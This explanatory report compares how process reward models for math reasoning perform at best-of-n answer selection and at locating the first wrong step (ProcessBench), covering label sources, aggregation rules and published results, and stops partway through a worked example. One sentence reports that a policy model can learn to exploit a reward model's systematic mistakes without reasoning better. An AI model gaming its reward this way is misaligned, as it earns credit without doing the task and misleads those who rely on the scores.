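# Why process reward models can improve best-of-n answer selection yet miss erroneous reasoning steps

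## What do best-of-n and step-level error detection each measure?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score and is trained only on whether final answers are right. Researchers test PRMs mainly in two ways. Best-of-n measures how often the solution a PRM picks from n attempts at the same problem has the right final answer. Step-level error detection measures how well the PRM can locate the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none.

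A small example shows what a step is. A class of 30 students took a test; 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The class average is 84. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, print an attempt at this problem by a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, which goes wrong. Shortened to five steps, it runs:

1. The average is the sum of all the scores divided by the number of students.
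2. The sum is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2.
3. This equals 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100.
4. That is 1680 + 720 + 100 = 2500.
5. 2500 ÷ 30 = 83.33, so the average is 83.33.

Each numbered line is a step. In practice, researchers split solutions at line breaks, so a step is a line or a short paragraph. Step 3 contains the error because it changes one of the two scores of 100 to 80. Steps 4 and 5 add no new mistakes.

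An ORM returns one number for all five lines, ideally close to 0. A PRM returns five numbers, and ideally the third is the first low one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* and most later work treat these numbers as probabilities. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes an ORM's output as p = ORM(q, x), the probability that solution x to problem q has the correct final answer. A PRM takes the problem, the steps so far and the current step, and outputs the probability that the current step is correct. Each step's score depends on that step and everything before it, so the last step's score depends on the entire solution, as an ORM's score does.

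A PRM can help the policy model, which writes the candidate solutions, in several ways. The simplest is answer selection, where the policy model makes many attempts and the PRM chooses among them. A PRM can also guide a search over unfinished solutions. In beam search, for instance, the program keeps a few promising partial solutions, extends each of them and drops those with low scores; *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps four at a time. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, a PRM supplies a reward after every step instead of one at the end. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used this method to raise the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 28.6% to 33.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 31.3% using an ORM's reward. However, *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy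 model can learn to exploit a PRM's systematic mistakes without reasoning any better.

The remaining use is checking reasoning, for a reader who wants to know where an argument fails and may have no answer key. A PRM that chose good answers but could not locate errors would be of little use for this purpose, though it would still be useful for answer selection.

### Where step labels come from

A program can easily label solutions for an ORM by comparing each final answer with the known one. Individual steps have no known answers to compare against, so researchers get step labels from people, from another language model, or from the final answers a model reaches when it continues the solution from that step.

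Lightman and colleagues used human labellers to build PRM800K, the dataset that OpenAI released with their paper. The labellers read solutions that a fine-tuned GPT-4 had written to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They marked each step positive, negative or, in ambiguous cases, neutral, and in nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but had no worked reference solution. The training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions have wrong answers because the researchers deliberately picked wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highly. They did this because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The labelling was slow and needed supervision. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of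 30 screening questions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls human annotation reliable but expensive and hard to scale.

A language model can do the labelling, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The model is given the problem, the solution and written instructions, and it judges each step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, to label 860,000 samples this way. The method scales easily, but the labels include the judge's errors. If the judge misses a mistake, the PRM is trained on that mistake as an example of a correct step.

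With Monte Carlo rollouts, no one judges the step at all. Shao and colleagues, who introduced the method as a replacement for human labels, cut a solution off after a given step and had a second model, the completer, finish it N times from that point. They then compared the N final answers with the known one. If k of the N completions end in the right answer, the two kinds of label are:

- hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0
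- soft label = k / N

If the class-average solution is cut after step 2 and six of N = 8 completions reach 84, step 2 gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.75. If no completion from step 3 reaches 84, that step gets 0 on both. Shao and colleagues used eight completions per step and trained on hard labels, with about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 to MATH. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas, also with eight completions. *Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which is different from the step being correct. A model that predicts this potential is, strictly speaking, a value model.

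### Best-of-n

The best-of-n test uses a set of problems with known answers, commonly MATH500, the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues kept out of their training data. For each problem, the policy model writes n solutions, and the PRM scores every step of each. An aggregation rule then combines each solution's step scores into one number. The experimenter keeps the solution with the highest number and checks its final answer but not its steps. The reported result is the percentage of problems for which that answer is correct. Lightman and colleagues used values of n up to 1,860, Shao and colleagues went up to 256, and Zhang and colleagues mostly used 8.

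Three rules for combining step scores into a solution score are common. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are treated as independent. The product is slightly biased against long solutions because each extra step multiplies it by a number below 1. Shao and colleagues take the minimum, so a solution's score is that of its weakest step. The third rule uses only the final step's score. Some researchers average the step scores instead, as in *VersaPRM* (2025).

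The choice of rule can change which solution wins. Suppose that a PRM gives the five steps of the class-average solution the scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.40, and gives the five steps of a correct rival 0.90, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Rule | Flawed solution, answer 83.33 | Correct solution, answer 84 | Solution kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.02 | 0.17 | correct |
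| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.30 | correct |
| Final step only | 0.40 | 0.30 | flawed |

With real PRMs, the gap between scoring rules is sometimes small. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) adopts the final-step rule after finding it marginally better than the product for its own PRM. In a single comparison, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that classify each step as right or wrong and the minimum for those that output real-valued scores. Math-Shepherd falls in the first group, although Shao and colleagues had scored solutions with the minimum. A best-of-n figure therefore depends on the scoring rule and the policy model that generated the solutions, as well as on the PRM.

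Best-of-n accuracy is easier to interpret alongside majority voting and pass@n. Majority voting picks the most frequent final answer among the n solutions and needs no reward model, so a PRM that cannot beat it adds nothing. Pass@n is the share of problems for which at least one of the n solutions has the right answer, so it is the upper limit for any method that selects among them. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on seven benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 66.2% and pass@8 averaged 74.7%, so a PRM could improve on majority voting by at most 8.5 points on average. On GSM8K, the maximum gain was only 1.4 points, from 96.7% to 98.1%.

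That narrow band follows from the design. Every PRM fails on problems where none of the eight solutions is right, which were about a quarter of the problems in that experiment, averaged over the benchmarks, and every PRM succeeds where all eight are right. PRMs can differ only on problems with a mixture of right and wrong answers, where a PRM succeeds if it gives its highest score to a solution with the right answer. The absolute scores don't matter, so a solution that scores 0.3 is selected if the others score 0.2. The location of the low scores within a solution matters only through the aggregation rule. Because only answers are graded, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as a success, a weakness of automatic grading that Lightman and colleagues acknowledged from the start.

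### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the most widely used test of step-level error detection. Human experts marked the first error in each of its 3,400 solutions, which were generated by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each of its four subsets takes its problems from a different existing dataset.

| Subset | Level | Solutions with an error | Fully correct solutions |
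|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 207 | 193 |
| MATH | competition | 594 | 406 |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 661 | 339 |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 759 | 241 |

Half of the solutions in each subset have correct final answers. The last two columns are uneven because the experts also found errors in some solutions with correct final answers.

Before annotation, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to redraw the paragraph breaks so that steps were roughly comparable across the twelve models that wrote the solutions. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and worked with a reference solution. Three of them had to agree on the same location, and the researchers discarded the solution if no three agreed after five had tried, which removed about 30% of the solutions. Agreement was much harder to reach on difficult problems. Among the solutions they kept, the first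 three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Zheng and colleagues concede that some olympiad-level labels may be wrong, so small differences between PRMs on those subsets deserve some caution.

For each solution, the model being tested outputs the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Later errors do not count, because their status is debatable. For example, step 4 of the class-average solution adds correctly but uses the wrong numbers. The location must match exactly, so a model that passed step 3 of that solution and flagged step 4 would get no credit, even though it had detected a problem.

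The usual way to turn a PRM's scores into a predicted error position is a cut-off. The first step that scores below it is the predicted error, and if no step does, the prediction is −1. With a cut-off of 0.5 on the invented scores above, the PRM correctly finds the error at step 3 of the flawed solution but also reports one at step 5 of the correct solution. The same ten scores therefore give the right answer in best-of-n under the product or minimum rule but the wrong prediction in one of the two error-detection cases. Many PRMs instead classify each step as right or wrong directly, and the first step classified as wrong is the prediction. For PRMs that give only a score on an arbitrary scale, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the GSM8K subset and used it for the other three. Tuning the cut-off separately for each subset improved the two PRMs concerned by at most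 about four points, so it does not explain large differences between models.

Results on ProcessBench take the form of an F1 score. Let E be the accuracy on solutions that contain an error, where a hit means the exact first wrong step, and C the accuracy on fully correct solutions, where a hit means the answer −1. Then

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, E and C, whereas in ordinary classification it combines precision and recall. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K. On the GSM8K subset it had E = 53.1% and C = 95.3%, so its F1 is 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2, compared with a plain average of 74.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the weaker accuracy, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of the two. A model that always answers −1 has C = 100% but E = 0, so its F1 is 0. A model that finds an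 error in every solution also has an F1 of 0, because its C is 0. Researchers usually report the F1 for each subset and the unweighted average of the four.

Unlike best-of-n, the benchmark never compares solutions to the same problem with one another. A PRM has to judge each solution correctly on its own and give low scores to the right steps. Every PRM is tested on solutions from the same fixed mixture of twelve policy models.

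### Which test came first

Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward models only by best-of-n in May 2023, about a year and a half before ProcessBench appeared. For error detection, they showed a handful of annotated solutions, including the class-average example and some where the PRM missed the mistake. Shao and colleagues used best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They labeled 160 steps by hand to check their automatic training labels, but did not test the finished PRM on those steps. Suitable test data was also scarce. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in the PRM800K test set that could be used for finding errors, because the rest stop at the first error.

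Zheng and colleagues objected to evaluating PRMs by best-of-n because its results reveal little about how well a PRM assesses steps and depend heavily on the policy model. Step-level benchmarks became common only from late 2024, with ProcessBench and then PRMBench in 2025. *BioPRM* (2026) credits these two benchmarks with exposing the limits of learned step verifiers. Papers that introduce a new PRM now often report both best-of-n and step-level results, as Zhang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues do.

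Researchers compared the results of the two tests and found that they do not always rank PRMs in the same order. A PRM can pick right answers more often than other PRMs but be worse at finding the step where a solution goes wrong.

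## Do the models that select answers best also find errors best?

The models that select answers best often do not find errors best. In the most direct test, from January 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained one base model on three kinds of step label and measured how well each resulting PRM did both tasks. The three PRMs ranked in opposite order on the two tasks. However, they differed by only about one point in answer selection, and those differences depended on the aggregation rule. Comparisons across more PRMs give firmer evidence that PRMs with almost the same best-of-n accuracy can be tens of points apart at finding errors.

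### One base model, three kinds of label

Every PRM in the experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part of the model that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a score, then trained each model to classify steps as right or wrong.

For the rollout labels, the researchers collected 860,000 samples from the Qwen2-Math models and had Qwen2.5-Math models complete the solutions from each step. The judge labels were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's verdicts on the same samples. The human labels came from the 264,000 PRM800K samples that remained after they removed duplicates of test problems. They also trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

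For best-of-8, all the PRMs used the product rule on the seven benchmarks and the solutions that gave majority voting its average of 66.2%.

| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
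| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Majority voting, no PRM | – | 66.2 | – |

The models in the top three rows rank in exactly opposite orders on the two tests, but the Math-Shepherd PRM is last on both. The two PRMs trained on rollout labels differ by 1.6 points on best-of-8, more than the 1.0-point gap between the better of them and the PRM trained on human labels. Rollout labels therefore don't guarantee good answer selection.

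The comparison between rollout and judge labels is the cleanest, because only the labels differ. Judge labels raised F1 by 6.4 points and lowered best-of-8 accuracy by 0.6 points. The human-labelled data used different solutions, written by GPT-4, and had less than a third as many samples. Some of the difference between the PRM trained on that data and the others could therefore come from the solutions rather than from who labelled them.

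The advantage of human labels at finding errors also depends on how hard the problems are. Here are the F1 scores on each subset of ProcessBench:

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 samples | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels is the best of the three at finding errors. On the two olympiad subsets, its F1 is less than half that of the PRM trained on human labels. The human labels covered only MATH problems, so training on similar problems does not explain the second model's good results on olympiad problems.

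### How much of the reversal could be chance?

Zhang and colleagues report one score per PRM, without error bars. Based on the number of test items, the standard error of the average F1 scores is roughly one point, which is how much a score would typically change with a different set of problems of the same size. The gaps between the label sources are 6.4 and 10.0 points, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain their order on error detection.

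The best-of-8 ranking is much less reliable. The three PRMs' scores differ by at most one point, and all three do worse than majority voting. About 70% of the gap between rollout and human labels comes from one benchmark of quantitative reasoning problems, Minerva Math, where the PRM trained on rollout labels scored 41.9% and the one trained on human labels scored 37.1%. On the other six benchmarks, the gap ranges from 1.0 point in favour of rollout labels to 0.4 points in favour of human labels, with an average of 0.4 points in favour of rollout labels.

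Minerva Math's published scores move in steps of about 0.37 points, which implies that it has only about 272 problems. If so, the two PRMs selected a correct answer on 114 and 101 of them. Because Minerva Math counts as much as MATH in the average, this difference of 13 problems accounts for most of the gap between the PRMs' average scores.

The difference of 13 problems, or 4.8 points, is between 1.8 and 3.6 standard errors, depending on how often the two PRMs succeeded on the same problems. Both chose from the same eight solutions to each problem, which removes some of the randomness. If they had been tested on separate sets of 272 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.2 points, and a 4.8-point gap would mean very little. At least one of the eight solutions was right on only 134 problems, so the PRMs' successes must overlap a good deal. If they overlap as little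 as possible, the PRM trained on rollout labels succeeded on 33 problems where the other failed, and the PRM trained on human labels succeeded on 20 where the other failed. The gap is then 1.8 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of 2. If they overlap as much as possible, the counts are 13 and 0 and the gap is 3.6 standard errors.

The gap on Minerva Math is probably not pure chance, but it is the largest of seven gaps, and the largest of several measured differences tends to overstate the true difference. It would be reasonable to treat the lead of rollout labels on best-of-8 as small and unproven.

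Randomness in training also affects the scores, so a second PRM trained on the same data would not score exactly the same. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. They trained eight PRMs on three million samples with rollout labels, each time requiring more of the eight completions to succeed before a step counted as correct. As the requirement rose from at least one success to all eight, best-of-8 accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.4% and F1 from 40.2 to 29.5. None of the best-of-8 scores was more than about 0.2 points from a straight line, so randomness in training seems to be smaller than the gaps between label sources. All eight PRMs were tested on the same problems, so the experiment doesn't show how the scores would change on other problems. When only the strictness of the rollout labels changed, the PRMs that selected answers worse also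 found errors worse.

The reversal also depends on how the step scores are combined. The conference version of the paper shows best-of-8 accuracy for the same PRMs under all three aggregation rules:

| Training labels | Product | Minimum | Final step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 samples | 65.9 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Judge | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.3 |
| Human | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |

With the minimum rule, the reversal disappears. The PRMs trained on judge and human labels tie, 1.5 points ahead of the one trained on rollout labels, which they also beat on ProcessBench. With the final-step rule, the reversal doubles to 2.0 points and the PRM trained on rollout labels overtakes majority voting. Zhang and colleagues argue that the final-step rule suits rollout labels best because the last estimate of success is based on the whole solution. If each PRM uses its best rule, the one trained on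 rollout labels scores 66.7 and the other two score 65.6, so the reversal remains but is smaller than with the final-step rule. However, choosing the best rule after seeing the results slightly favours every PRM.

### Eleven PRMs compared

Zhang and colleagues also ran both tests on eleven PRMs, a broader check than comparing three or four versions of one model. Most of the eleven came from other groups. Two of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72-billion-parameter version, were the paper's final models, trained only on samples where rollouts and a judge agreed on the location of the error. The best-of-8 scores below again use the product rule and solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

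| PRM | Source of training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | rollouts and judge | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | rollouts and judge | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | rollouts | 64.9 | 26.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | – | 64.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | rollouts | 64.3 | 28.9 |
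| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | – | 64.2 | 36.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | rollouts | 64.2 | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | rollouts | 64.2 | 28.4 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | final answers | 62.0 | 31.3 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | final answers | 61.6 | 31.2 |

Seven of the eleven score between 64.2% and 64.9% on best-of-8, but their F1 scores range from 26.6 to 56.5. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B ties with the PRM trained on human labels at 64.9% but has less than half its F1. Among these seven, best-of-8 scores do not predict which models locate errors well. An outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters scores higher on best-of-8, at 68.9%, but its F1 of 38.9 is within the range of the seven.

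The same two PRMs, both released with the paper, lead both tests by a clear margin. They are the only PRMs of the eleven that beat majority voting (66.2%).

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It equals 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlation between best-of-8 and F1, calculated here from the published averages, is 0.53 for all eleven PRMs and 0.14 without the two released by Zhang and colleagues, who do not report a correlation.

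Both correlations are imprecise. The 0.14 measured across nine PRMs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the 0.53 measured across eleven is compatible with one from about −0.1 to 0.9. Removing a single PRM from the nine can also change the correlation a lot. It would be 0.54 without RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B and −0.15 without the PRM trained on PRM800K. Including or excluding the paper's own two PRMs also affects the comparison. They were made by the same recipe, so they aren't fully independent evidence, but excluding them removes the only PRMs that improve on majority voting.

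The correlation also changes with the details of the best-of-n test. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with other aggregation rules, with 64 solutions per problem on a partly different set of six benchmarks, and with a larger policy model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. The correlations with F1 in each case, also calculated here, are:

| Best-of-n test | Nine PRMs | All eleven |
|---|---|---|
| n = 8, 7B policy model, product | 0.14 | 0.53 |
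| n = 8, 7B policy model, minimum | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| n = 8, 7B policy model, final step | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| n = 64, 7B policy model, product | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| n = 8, 72B policy model, product | −0.17 | 0.37 |

The paper's main results use the product rule, which produces the weakest agreement between answer selection and error detection of the three rules. Under the minimum rule, for example, the PRM trained on human labels leads RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B by 2.1 points instead of tying with it. The two are also 2.1 points apart with best-of-64. With the 72-billion-parameter policy model they are almost level again, at 69.3% and 69.4%, and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data scores slightly higher than both, at 69.5%, despite an F1 of 28.9.

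None of these correlations is strongly negative, so the exact reversal in the three-label experiment is not a general pattern. Together they suggest a weak or moderate positive relationship, which is not strong enough for best-of-n results to replace a test of error detection.

Zhang and colleagues also ran both tests on ordinary language models with no PRM training. They told the models to check each solution paragraph by paragraph, and in best-of-8 they kept the solution with the highest proportion of steps judged correct. QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen model trained to reason at length, had an F1 of 71.5, nearly as high as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but its best-of-8 accuracy was 65.3%, below majority voting. This was partly due to the scoring method, since all solutions without a flagged step tie for first place. When the same model compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, its accuracy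 rose to 67.6%, equal to that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Its ability to find errors was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how its judgements were turned into a choice.

### A second team's results

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, September 2025) reports results for many of the same PRMs and for two new ones. The new PRMs were trained with the SCAN method, which uses rollout labels but corrects some of their errors. The larger one, SCAN-Pro, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 197,000 samples, compared with 1.5 million for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

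For best-of-8, Ding and colleagues ran every PRM on a single set of solutions and used the minimum rule. They used four benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH, College Math and OlympiadBench), so their averages are not comparable with those in the previous tables. They tested the PRMs once with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy model and once with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model from Meta. They took the ProcessBench scores of the existing PRMs from earlier work. These are the ten PRMs for which all three results are available:

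| PRM | Best-of-8, Qwen solutions (%) | Best-of-8, Llama solutions (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniversalPRM-7B | 69.8 | 56.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.1 | 55.4 | 73.5 |
| SCAN-Pro | 70.1 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| SCAN-Base | 69.1 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 69.3 | 57.5 | 42.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 69.2 | 57.4 | 31.3 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 68.3 | 56.7 | 31.2 |
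| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 68.7 | 53.3 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 69.0 | 53.2 | 26.6 |
| Majority voting | 68.7 | 53.2 | – |

SCAN-Pro and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B tie at 70.1% on Qwen's solutions, but their F1 scores differ by 14.4 points. The tie at 64.9% in Zhang and colleagues' results follows the same pattern, and this one is between two of the best selectors.

However, the PRMs' overall ranking on Qwen's solutions follows F1 fairly closely. The rank correlation for the ten PRMs, also calculated for this report, is 0.84, although their selection scores span less than two points. On Llama's solutions, the correlation falls to 0.20. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has the second-highest F1 of the ten but beats only the two RLHFlow models at selection. EurusPRM-Stage2 has an F1 of 31.3 and selects the right answer 2.0 points more often. Scores on Llama's solutions also vary more,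 spanning 4.3 points, and all but the two RLHFlow models improve on majority voting by at least 2 points.

One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained only on solutions by Qwen models, so it may judge solutions in a different style less accurately. SCAN-Pro's training data include 71,000 samples from a small Llama model. But SCAN-Base, which was trained only on Qwen solutions, also did better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, at 56.6%, so unfamiliar solutions can't be the whole reason.

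Ding and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to the training labels. They describe rollout labels as a coarse but strong signal of a solution's overall quality, which is enough for best-of-n. ProcessBench requires a model to locate the error exactly, and a powerful language model can do this by reading the solution step by step. In their view, this is why Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training labels had been checked by a 72-billion-parameter judge, matched SCAN-Pro on best-of-n and beat it on ProcessBench.

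They tested part of this explanation by adding labels from QwQ-32B to SCAN's rollout labels. With about 100,000 samples, the new PRM reached an F1 of 60.8 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 56.8 and 69.1% for SCAN-Base, which had about as many samples but no QwQ-32B labels. Error detection improved as the explanation predicts, but only by 4.0 points, and the new PRM was still 12.7 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Differences in the amount of data or in the judge could account for the remaining gap. The explanation also does little to account for the PRMs that do badly on both tests. The RLHFlow models, for example, learned from rollout labels, and on Llama's solutions they select answers no better than majority voting does.

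### Do best-of-n scores hold up when another team runs the test?

The two teams tested eight of the same PRMs, so their scores can be compared to check for noise, which neither paper does. Both teams took their solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the scores are directly comparable when Zhang and colleagues' results are limited to the minimum rule and the four benchmarks that Ding and colleagues used.

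| PRM | Zhang and colleagues (%) | Ding and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 67.3 | 69.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 65.9 | 68.3 |

Four of the PRMs' scores changed by less than a point. The other four gained between 1.5 and 2.9 points, and EurusPRM-Stage2 rose from seventh place to fourth. Majority voting changed by only 0.3 points, so the sampled solutions are unlikely to be the main cause. Differences in how each team loaded the PRMs, split the solutions into steps or computed the scores seem more likely. These gains exceed the one-point spread in the three-label experiment, although PRMs that one team trains and tests with the same software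 should be less affected by such shifts.

The comparison also matters for the rank correlations. The four PRMs that gained most all have an error-detection F1 of about 31 or less. Their higher best-of-8 scores narrowed an already small gap in answer selection, leaving them less than two points behind PRMs with twice their F1.

### Cases where one method leads on both tests

Not all later papers that report both tests find a conflict. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026) trains PRMs from final answers alone and reports better results than other PRMs of that kind on both error identification and best-of-n, with several base models and policy models. Its training data were the Math-Shepherd solutions without their rollout labels. The method assumes that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong, so training attributes a wrong answer mostly to the steps that look most suspicious.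 The paper criticizes rollout labels because a step's score depends on what comes after it, which makes the actual error hard to locate. The paper compares its method only with PRMs trained from final answers or rollouts, so it is unclear whether the method would also outperform PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

The two abilities can also be correlated outside mathematics. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, models that judged single steps more accurately also tended to judge final outcomes more accurately (correlation 0.81). However, some models with similar outcome accuracy differed markedly in how accurately they judged steps.

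## How can a model pick right answers without locating wrong steps?

A PRM can pick right answers without locating wrong steps because best-of-n and ProcessBench use its scores differently. Best-of-n only requires the PRM to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, whereas ProcessBench requires a single cut-off that separates correct steps from wrong ones across all problems. A PRM can therefore succeed at best-of-n every time and still have an F1 of 0 on ProcessBench.

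### Which problems decide a best-of-n score

PRMs can differ in best-of-n only on problems with a mixture of right and wrong answers. Let a be the share of problems with only right answers and m the share with a mixture. Let s be the PRM's selection accuracy, meaning the share of mixed problems on which its top-scoring solution has the right answer. Then

best-of-n accuracy = a + m × s

The PRM affects only s. The policy model, the problems and n determine a and m. If s is 1, the formula gives a + m, which is pass@n. Picking a solution at random gives a + m × r, where r is the average share of right answers among the solutions to mixed problems. That is also the policy model's expected accuracy with a single attempt, so a PRM improves on this by m × (s − r).

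Suppose the sampled answers are all right for 45% of problems, mixed for 30% and all wrong for 25%. A PRM that chooses correctly on 70% of the mixed problems scores 45 + 21 = 66% overall. One that chooses correctly on 80% of them scores 69%, so a ten-point difference in selection accuracy on mixed problems changes the overall score by only three points.

The same shrinkage affects the best-of-8 results of Zhang and colleagues. They do not report a, but it cannot be higher than the lowest PRM score, because every PRM succeeds when all eight answers are right. The lowest average was 61.6% and pass@8 was 74.7%, so at least 13.1% of problems had both right and wrong answers. A one-point gap between two PRMs, like the one between rollout and human labels, therefore corresponds to at most about eight points of selection accuracy, and probably fewer.

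Mistakes in the two directions also have unequal effects on s. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse a simplified reward model that either accepts or rejects a whole solution. Let p be the chance that the policy model's solution is right, α the chance that the reward model accepts a wrong solution and β the chance that it rejects a right one. With enough samples, the reward model almost certainly accepts at least one solution, and the chosen solution is a random draw from the accepted ones. Best-of-n accuracy then approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right:

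p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

If half of the sampled solutions are right (p = 0.5), a reward model that accepts every right solution and 20% of the wrong ones levels off at 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% accuracy, however many solutions it can choose from. A reward model that rejects every wrong solution and half of the right ones approaches 100% accuracy. It needs more samples to approach that limit, but with eight it accepts at least one solution 90% of the time.

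A PRM that rejects half of the correct solutions in ProcessBench has 50% accuracy on fully correct solutions (C), so its F1 cannot exceed 67 even if it locates every error. An overly strict PRM can therefore be excellent at selecting answers but mediocre at detecting errors.

The formula is only a guide for real PRMs, because they give graded scores. A wrong solution with a high score does no harm if a right one scores higher. The simplified analysis also treats the PRM's mistakes on different solutions as independent, but a policy model may repeat the same mistake in several solutions and mislead the PRM each time.

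### Four solutions scored by two models

The next example completely separates picking right answers from locating wrong steps. A policy model writes four three-step solutions to one problem, and two PRMs score them. The scores are invented.

| Solution | Final answer | First wrong step | Outcome-like PRM | Step-checking PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | none | 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 |
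| 2 | right | step 2 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.20 |
| 3 | wrong | step 2 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 4 | wrong | step 1 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |

Under the minimum rule, the outcome-like PRM gives the four solutions scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.10. It selects Solution 1, so best-of-4 succeeds. Selecting Solution 2 would also have counted as a success, despite its wrong step.

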